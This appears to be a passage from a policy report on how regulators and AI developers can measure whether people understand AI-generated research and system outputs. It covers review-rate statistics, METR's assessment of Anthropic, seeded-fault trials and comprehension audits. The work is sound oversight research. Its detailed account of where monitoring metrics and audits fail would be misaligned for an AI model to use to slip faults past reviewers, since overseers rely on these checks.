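At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed up to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments dated 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that they had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

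The announced deadlines don't mention staff understanding, but the standards could still include it. Much depends on what the auditors examine. Anthropic and OpenAI hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Bodkin and colleagues observe that its audits check whether management processes exist, not what the staff involved understand. The broadest audit proposal they found would let auditors interview staff, but the interviews would cover how those processes work in practice.

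| Law or commitment | Does it reach internal research? | Does it require understanding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Disputed; probably yes for systems that staff in the EU use for product research | Companies must support AI literacy, but staff need not reach any set level |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Only if the system also has a high-risk use, such as managing workers | The provider must make understanding possible; overseers need not demonstrate it |
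| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice | Yes for the development of models headed for the market; disputed for models used only internally | No; the Code mentions staff surveys about the company's safety framework as an example of good practice |
| California, SB 53 | Yes, for catastrophic risk from internal use | No, unless a developer writes it into its own framework |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Probably, on the Californian model | No |
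| White House Accord (voluntary) | Depends on the audits and on standards due in January 2027 | Not in the deadlines announced so far |

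## Indicators taken from development records and staff surveys

A developer can report some information about how well its staff understand their own research before any law requires it. Its systems already log who reviewed each code change, how often engineers interrupted an agent and when someone found a bug, and it can also survey its staff. These sources provide only proxy indicators, which can hold steady while understanding falls, or fall while understanding holds steady.

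### The gap between oversight needed and achieved

Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and having informed control over it. They suggest tracking the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much people actually achieve. The gap widens when agents produce more work, make more errors or take part in more important decisions. It also widens when people review less or lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. Having the capacity for oversight isn't enough, because a company may employ fifty engineers who could review its training code and still let none of them do it to avoid delaying the next experiment.

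Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics. Most, such as the share of research spending that goes to computing power, track how much research AI does or how fast AI is improving. Four relate more directly to human understanding: how researchers spend their time, how much AI shapes important decisions, how many defects are found in AI-generated work, and what staff report in surveys.

To measure how researchers spend their time, a company would install software on their computers that uses AI to classify the activity on the screen. The company would then report the share of time spent writing code, directing agents, reviewing agents' output and so on. Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility as moderate because someone has to build the software and staff have to tolerate it. The data could show review time falling behind output. For example, if a team still spends four hours a week on review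 after its output has tripled, each hour has to cover three times as much work. But the software can't measure concentration, and it misses work done away from the computer, such as when a researcher works out on the walk home what is wrong with an experiment.

People who sign off on important decisions, such as launching a large training run, would fill in a short questionnaire about whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made recommendations that were adopted "without significant modification", and what oversight the AI had. A company could add these questions to its existing approval forms, but would first have to decide which decisions count as important. Staff may play down the AI's role to protect their reputations. Even an honest answer is ambiguous, since a manager who adopts a recommendation unchanged may have studied it for a week or skimmed it. The answers would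 also reveal company strategy, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

The defect metric takes the most work. The company draws a random sample of AI-generated code changes, data analyses and logs of training runs. For each one, it records whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, and what defects were found, when, and how serious they were. It then reports the share of outputs with defects and the time to discovery. This is the only one of the four metrics that measures whether oversight worked, but it misses defects that nobody has found. A team may report few defects because it understands its code poorly, and Chan and colleagues warn that existing checks may be better at catching human mistakes than AI ones. Comparing reviewed with unreviewed work can also mislead, because reviewers find defects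 that would otherwise go uncounted and teams tend to send their riskiest changes for review. Counting only the defects that surface after the work is in use removes the first distortion but not the second.

Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. For example, a growing role for AI in important decisions and rising defects in its work are more worrying together than either trend alone. They also caution that many of the metrics lag, so the automation has already happened by the time one looks bad.

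### Asking the staff

Surveys are the easiest of the four to run, but the answers may not be reliable. Chan and colleagues suggest asking how much faster AI makes a given task, how many hours it saves and how the respondent's job has changed. These questions are about productivity, but a company could just as easily ask its engineers whether they could explain their last ten changes without help.

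*METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes a 2025 trial in which experienced open-source developers worked 19% more slowly with AI but thought it had sped them up. METR tried to repeat the trial but couldn't complete it, partly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even as a control group. Someone who can't tell whether a tool saves them time, which they could check with a clock, probably can't judge how well they understand its output either.

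Survey results also depend on how questions are worded. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, it asked how much more value they created with AI, rather than how long the same tasks would have taken without it. The two questions can have different answers because AI changes which tasks people take on. For example, a researcher might use AI to save days of work on a dashboard that adds little value and that nobody would have built by hand.

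Anthropic has used a staff survey to argue that the risks from automated research were low. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence either way, citing the sample size, the coarseness and framing of the questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Even an accurate average would be hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes Anthropic's estimate that the fourfold uplift its staff reported from the Mythos model would have to be roughly ten times larger to double the pace of AI progress. The post's rough guess is that a fivefold gain would be enough, rather than a fortyfold one, if "productivity" means how fast a person gets through their work. A survey of comprehension would have the same problem. If 80% of engineers reported that they understood their team's code "well", nobody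 would know how many serious errors would still get through.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) mostly reports on activity. By mid-August the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although the company's computing power had also grown. OpenAI concedes that such counts are easy to gather but hard to interpret.

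Two of its other figures come closer to measuring comprehension, and the first is the intervention rate. Over six months, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. Bodkin and colleagues consider this rate the closest thing to a proxy for understanding that either company publishes, but they note that it doesn't distinguish an engineer who read the code and saw a flaw from one who saw the program crash and told the agent to try again. A fall in the rate would also be ambiguous, because the agents might need less correction or people might have stopped following closely enough to correct them.

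The other figure is the number of questions researchers post in one of OpenAI's main internal channels for technical help, which has fallen. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting also saw attendance drop, and one stopped holding them. OpenAI attributes this to agents being good at fixing infrastructure problems, which is probably right. But a colleague who answers a question often also explains how the system works, and learns what others find confusing. If an agent just fixes the fault, neither person learns much. A developer that wanted to know whether its staff were learning less would have to test them, because the number of posts would fall either way.

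Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers similar topics. Bodkin and colleagues list figures on the share of research work that Claude leads (26%), the computing resources involved, and the company's ability to oversee agents' actions and intervene in them. The two companies' figures are hard to compare because Anthropic rates tasks by how much of the work AI does, while OpenAI reports how often its agents succeed and how often people step in. Neither set of figures measures what staff understand, and neither company has named a value at which it would slow down.

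### Five kinds of evidence in the records

Bodkin and colleagues propose five families of indicators that stay closer to what people do with AI-generated work. Four of them come from transcripts, the logs of what staff and agents wrote to each other:

- **Specification:** how concrete people's instructions are, and whether people maintain them as the work changes.
- **Interaction depth:** how often people probe, question or redirect what an agent is doing.
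- **Inspection:** how often and for how long people look at the output.
- **Documentation:** how complete and accurate the written explanation of the work is, and how much of it people revised.
- **Review:** how often people formally review AI-written code, how quickly, and with how many comments.

Shen and Tamkin's trial gives some support for interaction depth. Questioning the assistant about its code was associated with much better quiz scores, though only among six people. Apart from review, nobody has tested these indicators, and most require access to a developer's internal logs. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to use the indicators to choose which work to question people about, then check whether they predicted the results. They say a stable figure doesn't prove that comprehension is good, nor does a falling one prove that it is bad.

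### Code review in 2,135 public projects

Review is the only family of indicators that outsiders can already measure, because open-source projects review changes in public. On GitHub, a programmer proposes a change, others can approve it or comment on particular lines, and someone then merges it into the project. Bodkin and colleagues collected these records from 224 organisations, covering every public project from 179 AI developers and only the AI-related projects from 45 broader organisations such as Google and Microsoft. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter contained between 54,000 and 162,000 merged changes.

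The median regular contributor submitted about 6,300 lines of code in the first quarter of 2024 and 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026. By then about 17% of proposed changes carried some trace of AI, such as a signature left by the tool. The true share is higher, because some tools leave no trace and some projects erase it. The "non-AI" group therefore includes undetected AI-written code, which makes every comparison between the groups less accurate.

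Bodkin and colleagues also separated out 42 high-volume accounts, each of which merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. They classified these accounts by volume alone and don't claim that AI wrote the code. In June 2026, someone other than the author had reviewed 78.8% of non-AI changes, 71.2% of AI changes and 19.8% of changes from high-volume accounts. Since early 2024, the non-AI rate had barely moved from about 77%, while the rate for high-volume accounts had fallen from about 50%.

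Those accounts' share of all merged changes also rose, from 4.7% to 15.2%. The study's monthly counts imply that across all three groups, the share of merged changes with a human review fell from about 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026. A developer that left its automated accounts out of the total could truthfully report that its review rate was steady.

The figures above pool all changes, so a project with thousands of changes counts for far more than one with a few dozen. Bodkin and colleagues also calculated a rate for each project and weighted it by the number of active contributors. With this weighting, the gap almost disappears, with June rates of 78.2% for non-AI changes and 78.1% for AI changes.

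A developer's review rate can depend heavily on whether it is calculated across all changes or weighted by contributors. In an invented example, five people on one project merge 2,000 AI-written changes in a month and review 30% of them, while fifty people on another merge 200 and review 90%. Pooling the changes gives a review rate of 35%, while weighting by contributors gives 85%. The pooled rate is the better guide to how much of the code nobody else has looked at, and the weighted rate describes review habits on a typical contributor's project. A developer should publish both, since it could otherwise pick the more flattering one.

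Among the 332 projects active in every quarter of the study, the review rate for high-volume accounts was still 43.6% in June 2026. Much of the apparent collapse in that rate therefore came from projects that joined the sample later or were less consistently active.

### Why comments per line fell

In early 2024, reviewers in the study left 3.96 comments per thousand lines on non-AI changes. By June 2026, they left 1.82 on non-AI changes and 1.44 on AI changes, or 46% and 36% of the earlier rate. Bodkin and colleagues see this as a possible sign that reviewers are paying less attention.

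Part of the fall in comments per thousand lines comes from longer changes. A reviewer who leaves two comments on a 400-line change comments at a rate of five per thousand lines. The rate halves to 2.5 if the change also includes 400 lines of test data that need no discussion. The study's totals imply that the average reviewed non-AI change grew from about 366 lines to 603, while comments per change fell from about 1.45 to 1.10. If changes had stayed the same length, that drop in comments would have lowered the rate to about 3.0 per thousand lines rather than 1.82.

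Length also accounts for the difference between the two groups in June. The average reviewed AI change was about 772 lines and received 1.11 comments, almost the same number as a non-AI change. Reviewers seem to leave about one comment regardless of the size of the change.

The fall may still be a problem. If the additional lines contain real logic, a reviewer who makes the same number of remarks about twice as much code has probably examined it less closely. But the study counted every line added or deleted, up to 20,000 per change, including those in automatically generated files. It also left out remarks in the review's summary. A developer that reports comments per thousand lines should therefore also report the average length of a change, and preferably exclude generated files.

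Open-source projects also may not reflect what happens inside OpenAI or Anthropic. Open-source contributors may have reasons to hide their use of AI, and the companies may be replacing line-by-line review with other checks. A company could settle this in a few days by running the same calculations on its private code.

### What METR learned inside Anthropic

Outsiders would still have to trust the results. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best example so far of an outside body examining private data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave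 it free use of its models. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

METR assessed how fast Anthropic's research is going, not how well its staff understand that research, but the assessment shows how much a single published figure can leave out. METR's central estimate was that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speedup. Bot Mutiny reports that METR called this judgment substantially uncertain.

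Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speedup from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Readers of the public report could not have known that the estimate was so close to two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

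Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from what METR passed on, and it redacted most of the key evidence. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing but can't redo the analysis, which matters because METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

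Anthropic's stated reason was to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason would apply much less to comprehension metrics, because a rival learns nothing about training a model from the share of changes that somebody reviewed. Details of particular defects could give away technical secrets, but totals generally wouldn't. Companies may still resist publishing totals. Chan and colleagues expect defect figures to be sensitive, partly because they could reveal poor oversight. An auditor could hold the details, publish the totals and note anything the company had removed.

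### A sample reporting sheet

A developer could fill in most of the following sheet from records it already keeps, although the defect sample and the questionnaire on decisions would take some setting up. The figures are invented and cover one quarter.

| Line | Reported figure | What it can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged | 40,000 changes, averaging 640 lines (410 a year ago) | There is more to read | That anyone needed to read all of it |
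| Human review, automated accounts included | 68% of changes; 79% weighted by contributors | Nearly a third of changes had no second reader | That reviewers understood the rest |
| Comments on reviewed changes | 1.1 per change; 1.7 per thousand lines | Whether discussion is keeping pace with volume | That fewer comments mean less understanding |
| Time spent reviewing AI output | Median of 4 hours a week (4 a year ago) | Review time hasn't grown with output | How carefully people read |
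| Interventions | People stepped in during 55% of successful long tasks | Agents still need steering | Whether people saw the flaw or only the failure |
| Important decisions | Staff adopted the AI's recommendation largely unchanged in 6 of 20 | AI has real influence on decisions | Whether anyone weighed the alternatives |
| Serious defects found after release, in a random sample of 400 AI outputs | 4 of 280 reviewed; 5 of 120 unreviewed | Some errors are getting past the checks | The number still undiscovered, or that review caused the difference |
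| Direct tests of staff understanding | None | The company has not tested it | Anything about how much staff understand |

The lines on length, review and time are together reasonable evidence that this company's staff are reading a smaller share of its code than a year ago. The defect line can't yet show whether this matters, because nine defects are too few to show a trend and the worst ones may take months to surface. A regulator with only this sheet would have good reason to ask some engineers what their code does, but not enough evidence to conclude that they don't know.

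## Testing whether an overseer understands the system

Suppose it is 2028 and you are the regulator in the hiring example, deciding whether the vendor's scoring system meets Article 14. A recruiter at the retail chain has told you they don't know when the scores are unreliable. That was a direct test, but of only one person, who may have missed the training. You need to find out whether recruiters in general can learn the system's limits from what the vendor supplies.

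Langer, Lazar and Baum describe methods ranging from checklists to empirical trials. An auditor with a checklist confirms, for example, that the overseer has had adequate training, knows about automation bias, and has a stop button. Checklists are cheap, and one list can serve for many systems. But a ticked box shows only that the training took place, and no list can be complete, because there is always another requirement to add, such as a maximum length for an oversight shift. Langer, Lazar and Baum also warn that without testable standards, a company could justify almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best one possible.

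In an empirical trial, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, step in when they should and correct errors properly. The trial shows how people perform, but someone with a background in psychology or human-computer interaction has to design it and interpret the results. The results may also hold only for the setting tested. For example, recruiters who have ten minutes for each application may catch errors that they would miss with two.

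Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest that a trial could follow when a checklist doesn't give clear enough results. But a checklist can give a clear result even when oversight isn't working. If the chain had a signed training certificate for every recruiter, the checklist would have given you no reason to question any of them. It would be safer to decide whether to run a trial based on how much harm an unnoticed error could do.

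### Whether overseers catch errors

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that they assumed people were able to oversee the algorithms and that they created a false sense of security. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) cites cases in which human operators caught automated systems' errors, but adds that attempts to help overseers, such as training them or showing them the system's confidence in each output, seem to have had inconsistent effects.

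*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows how errors get past programmers who are trying to check for them. In the experiment, 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, made an error that failed the automated checks in two, and introduced a silent fault that passed the checks in the other two. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

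Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent faults with a recorded outcome. In 65 of those 71 cases they did more than run the required checks, but what they added was often generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the missing refunds, because the balance should be zero, but these generic checks might not. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that could expose the fault, but they misread it in five of those cases.

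A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that immediately followed a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people faced the second sequence, so this is weak evidence.

Real overseers might do better than 39% because they have more at stake. One participant said the tasks felt unimportant and so less worth the effort. Real overseers might also do worse, because most systems are much larger than a single function. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) points out that experiments on oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings. An authority therefore can't apply a detection rate from the literature to a hiring system. It needs evidence about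 that system and the people who use it.

### Five kinds of evidence

Training records are the weakest evidence of understanding. They show only that the recruiter attended a course and perhaps what it covered, so a missing record is more informative than one on file.

Self-ratings are little better. Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants after each task how confident they were that their code met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants failed to fix a silent fault, they answered 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work was more useful. The 16 participants who fixed only one of their two silent faults rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But people use such scales differently, so a recruiter who answers 4 hasn't necessarily been more careful than a colleague who answers 3.

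Knowledge questions test understanding directly. An inspector can ask the recruiter to explain, without consulting the manual, when the scores are unreliable, whether they are then too high or too low, and what to do about it. This takes a few minutes, and a wrong answer is good evidence of a gap in understanding. A right answer is less conclusive, because a recruiter can memorise the answer "career breaks" and still not notice one in a CV that lists jobs without dates.

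Predictions are harder to rehearse. The inspector could show the recruiter 20 pairs of applications that the system has already scored and ask which application in each pair scored higher. A recruiter who always picks the better candidate will answer incorrectly when the system has underrated someone returning from a long break, so the inspector should include plenty of those pairs. Someone who guessed would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. But a recruiter who can predict a bad score may still accept it on a busy day.

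A seeded-fault trial gives the strongest evidence of whether an overseer understands the system because it most closely resembles the overseer's job. Testers place known errors among sound outputs and check whether the overseer finds them.

### A trial with 40 outputs

Suppose a recruiter reviews 40 scored applications, and testers have made 10 of the scores wrong. The recruiter flags 13 of the 40.

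| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 faulty scores | 7 | 3 |
| 30 sound scores | 6 | 24 |

The detection rate is 70%, but a recruiter who flagged everything would achieve 100%. The testers also need the false-alarm rate, which is 6 out of 30, or 20%. Signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study how well people tell signals from noise, combines the two rates in a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

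d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It is 0.52 for 70% and −0.84 for 20%, so d′ is about 1.37. A recruiter who flagged faulty and sound scores at the same rate would have a d′ of zero.

A more suspicious recruiter might find nine of the faults but also flag 18 of the sound scores. That recruiter's d′ is only about 1.03, despite the higher detection rate. An authority might still prefer this recruiter if a missed fault loses an applicant a job and a false alarm takes up five minutes, so it should look at both rates as well as d′. False alarms still matter, because an overseer who overrules sound outputs adds new errors. The most demanding standard of oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) requires people to correct the system's bad outputs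 and trust its good ones well enough that the two together do better than either alone.

The trial's main weakness is its small size. With seven of 10 faults found, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 40% to 89%, and the interval for d′ from about 0.4 to 2.3. The recruiter might miss more than half of all faults or only one in nine. If the recruiter found 70 of 100 faults, the interval for the detection rate would narrow to between 60% and 78%. But a trial with 100 faults and the same mix of faulty and sound scores would need 400 applications. At five minutes each, these would take the recruiter 33 hours instead of just over three.

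An authority judging the vendor wants to know how recruiters in general perform, so it can spread the work across ten of them. But if all ten review the same 40 applications, their 100 results aren't independent, because they may all miss the same fault.

The choice of faults can matter more than the number. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 75% of the silent faults in the billing task but only 8% in the hardest task, a difference the researchers hadn't noticed in their pilot. A vendor that chose its own faults could get almost any result it wanted. An independent tester should choose them, preferably from errors the system has made.

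A trial also contains far more faults than ordinary work. If 1% of real scores were faulty, 1,000 applications would include 10 faulty scores. At the trial's rates, the recruiter would flag seven of them, along with 198 sound scores. After that many false alarms, most people would probably start flagging less, so the trial may overstate the share of faults the recruiter would catch at work.

Testers have to know what counts as a fault. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hiring system whose provider treats the results as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The system invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the result is unfair by the provider's measure. An overseer might reasonably disagree, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than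 on such ratios. Seeded-fault trials therefore work best with errors that nobody would dispute, such as a score based on the wrong person's CV.

### Finding faults without understanding the system

A recruiter can do well in the trial without understanding the system, by ranking the applicants personally and flagging every large disagreement with the AI. That would catch many errors, but the recruiter still couldn't say when the system fails, which applications deserve extra time, or whether a run of bad scores is serious enough to stop using it.

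An overseer can also understand a system and still fail to correct its errors. A recruiter may know all about career breaks and still overlook one at the end of a long shift. Gaube and colleagues note that someone who sees an error may lack the means to correct it. In four cases, participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study recognised the silent fault but failed to fix it.

Testers can separate these problems by adding a short interview. For each fault the recruiter flagged, they ask what is wrong with the score and where else the same error is likely. For each fault the recruiter missed, they point out the bad score and ask the recruiter to explain it. A recruiter who sees the problem at once probably needs more time or shorter shifts, which the chain can provide. One who still can't explain it doesn't understand the system well enough. If most trained recruiters can't explain the faults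 they missed, the vendor's instructions or design are probably at fault, and you have good evidence of a breach of Article 14.

### Proving automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14, which covers awareness of automation bias, is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will just add a warning to the instructions. They think this isn't enough, because the article requires effective oversight, and nobody can tell whether a warning worked without checking whether it made people aware of the bias. This reading is stricter than the word "enabled" suggests, and a vendor would contest it.

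Even on the stricter reading, an authority would struggle to prove that automation bias had occurred. One wrongly approved score isn't enough, because careful people also make mistakes. Re-enacting the oversight process as an experiment would probably cost too much and take too long. A standard test for automation bias might help one day, but a court might give it little weight, because psychologists still dispute how well a similar test for unconscious bias, the Implicit Association Test, predicts behavior.

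Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect authorities to rely on expert witnesses, who would review the conditions in which the overseers worked. An expert could look at what the vendor told recruiters about automation bias, and at time stamps showing how long the recruiters spent on each decision. If a recruiter approved 200 scores in 20 minutes, they can't have read the applications. But the chain might be at fault rather than the vendor, since employers control workload, a known cause of automation bias. The Act mentions the bias only in the provider's duties, although Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should have to address the causes they control.

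An ordinary seeded-fault trial, in which testers plant wrong scores, wouldn't show whether an AI system misleads recruiters, because a recruiter who misses those scores may simply be a poor judge of applications. Testers would also have to ask recruiters to assess similar applications without the AI. If recruiters judged 80% of applications correctly on their own but only 40% when the system showed a wrong score, the system would probably be misleading them.

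### What the draft standards cover

A European standard on human oversight, known in draft as prEN 18229-3, may eventually give authorities some help. Companies will not have to follow it. But if the European Commission accepts the standard and publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, authorities will have to presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. The German standards body DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

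DIN sells the draft but publishes its table of contents for free. The table lists a clause called "Testing for automation bias" directly after one on awareness of that bias. Both clauses and the next topic start on page 21, so the clause on testing takes up less than a page. By comparison, the requirements for remote biometric identification run from page 24 to page 26. No heading mentions a test of whether overseers understand the system's limitations. The closest headings cover training material, help with interpreting outputs, and the review of oversight assignments. A regulator may therefore have to devise its own test of understanding even after the standard is finished.

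The scope statement in *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the British standards body BSI, says the standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It could still affect deployers, because the standard will cover what the instructions for use should say about the competence overseers need, according to *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE. If the vendor had to state that recruiters must be able to recognise a career break and know how it affects the score, you could hold the chain to that requirement when judging its recruiters' competence under Article 26(2).

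The draft may still change. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that a related draft, on quality management, drew 1,288 comments and failed to win enough votes in the enquiry that closed in January. By July, Luxembourg's official data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), listed that standard as published, so a failed vote need not delay a standard for long. If a draft passes its enquiry vote, exceptional measures described in ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) allow the European standards bodies to publish it sooner by skipping the usual formal vote.

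A separate international document, ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was also still in development in July. According to its scope statement, it will advise organisations of every type on controlling and monitoring AI systems. Because it provides guidance rather than requirements, an authority could use it as a source of good practice but not as a pass-or-fail test for companies.

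### When to test again

A test result becomes less useful as the system, the staff or the work changes. Langer, Lazar and Baum leave open how often to repeat a trial, and mention system updates and staff changes as possible triggers.

An update to the model can make an overseer's knowledge outdated. Suppose an update fixes the problem with career breaks but causes the system to underrate people with foreign degrees. A recruiter who passed last year's test will now spend time on the wrong applications. The vendor should repeat its trial whenever an update changes the system's known limitations. The chain could ask its recruiters a few knowledge and prediction questions about the changes.

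New recruiters need their own test even if the system stays the same. The vendor's trial remains relevant as long as the new staff resemble its participants, but it would not if the chain replaced its recruiters with store managers who had never hired anyone. Experience seems to matter a good deal. In the programming experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. Familiarity with AI is a poor substitute for knowing the work, since how often participants used AI agents made no apparent difference.

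Each new use of the system needs a new trial. If the chain starts using it to choose staff for promotion, for example, the system will score different information and may make errors that no recruiter has seen.

Repeat trials also need new faults. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. One participant had begun to suspect "a trap in the questions". People who expect traps will probably look harder during a test than they do at work.

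None of these triggers would detect a recruiter who forgets the training by autumn. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest planting occasional known errors in ordinary work and responding to a miss with a break, a change of task or retraining. The chain would have to correct each planted score before it affected a real applicant. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance. Judging a recruiter on one miss would be unfair, because even someone who reliably catches 70% of faults will miss three in ten.

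## Auditing a sample of contributions by questioning the engineers

A seeded-fault trial needs many similar outputs and an agreed right answer for each. Research inside an AI developer rarely has either. For example, one team may rewrite the training code while another cleans data. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing comprehension of this kind of work directly, through a comprehension audit. Independent auditors choose a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. If nobody on the team can explain an important part, the work stops until somebody can.

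The auditors examine one contribution at a time. A contribution is a piece of research work that changes the company's products or beliefs and for which a person or team is accountable. Examples include a finished experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset, or a change to the training recipe. A contribution can be any size, and may consist of hundreds of code changes or the work of hundreds of agents running at once. Whoever directed the agents and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, including the parts the AI wrote.

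Bodkin and colleagues set three depths of understanding:

| Depth | What it covers | What the team must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, behaviour of the code, research process | Justify the main choices, explain unusual cases and ways the code can fail, and separate what they asked for from what they got |
| Familiarity | Key findings, analysis of results | Say what the evaluations measured, how the numbers came about and which anomalies turned up |
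| Limited | The model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour | Know no more than the field as a whole knows |

### From selection to the meeting

The process has six stages: training the auditors, monitoring the company's research, selecting contributions, auditing them, responding to the findings, and reviewing the programme. The auditors need specialist expertise in the work and roughly the same onboarding as a new technical employee, including access to the source code. They then follow code changes, experiments, the allocation of computing power, upcoming releases, and proxy indicators such as review comments.

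After choosing a contribution, the auditors prepare without telling the team. They read the specifications, code, results and records of decisions. If they conclude that the risk is low or that people were clearly engaged, they write a screening report explaining why they held no meeting, and a team can't fail on a screening report. Contributions chosen at random, however, must always go to a meeting, because the sample would lose its statistical value if some were skipped.

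The company chooses who attends, but the auditors check the names against the project's history and can require others to come. The meeting is held at short notice so that the team has no time to learn what it should already know. If the company misses the deadline, the contribution goes on hold, as if it had failed, until the meeting takes place.

The meeting lasts up to about ninety minutes. Engineers may use AI tools to find and display files, but not to analyse anything or compose an answer. Auditors may use AI to prepare and to look things up, but they must ask the questions and judge the answers from their own understanding. The audit covers what engineers understood when they approved the work, so they must say if an answer rests on something they learned later. If the only expert has left the company, engineers who keep building on that person's work have a limited time to learn it.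 Bodkin and colleagues suggest two months for important systems.

### The experiment harness

An invented case, which Claude drafted and Bodkin and colleagues edited, shows how such a meeting might go. A team of five has built a harness, a program that runs experiments automatically. It fine-tunes a model (trains it further) in many ways, scores each result, and sends the best version to a queue that other teams use. Coding agents wrote about 70% of the harness in six weeks. All its automated tests passed, and a colleague reviewed every change. The auditors picked the harness because the team's output had tripled while review comments per line had fallen.

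The team lead describes the system fluently. An auditor asks why the harness combines accuracy, regression tests and a safety score into a single number. The lead answers well, explaining that separate pass marks had held up too many experiments. The auditor then asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the lead replies that the harness would leave it out of the ranking.

The auditor asks to see where in the code this happens. A team member finds that the harness scores unfinished runs after all, filling in each missing measure with the median of the completed runs. The auditor asks whether an unfinished run has ever scored higher than a finished one, and the lead doesn't know.

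A run that crashed before its safety test would thus receive a middling safety score. If its accuracy was high enough, the harness would send its model to other teams as the best one. The team passes on design but fails on its code's behaviour, which is enough to fail the contribution. The harness can't promote any more models until the team finds out whether this has happened, corrects the scoring and shows that it now understands how the scoring works.

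A written questionnaire would have recorded "excluded from the ranking", and a marker who hadn't read the code would probably have accepted it. The follow-up exposed the gap because the auditor could ask for evidence to support a confident answer. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends similar questioning for doctoral students. When a student gives a definition, the examiner asks what breaks without one of its conditions, and when an argument fails, the examiner has the student find and repair the fault. Students can prepare with AI as much as they like, but they have to answer in person.

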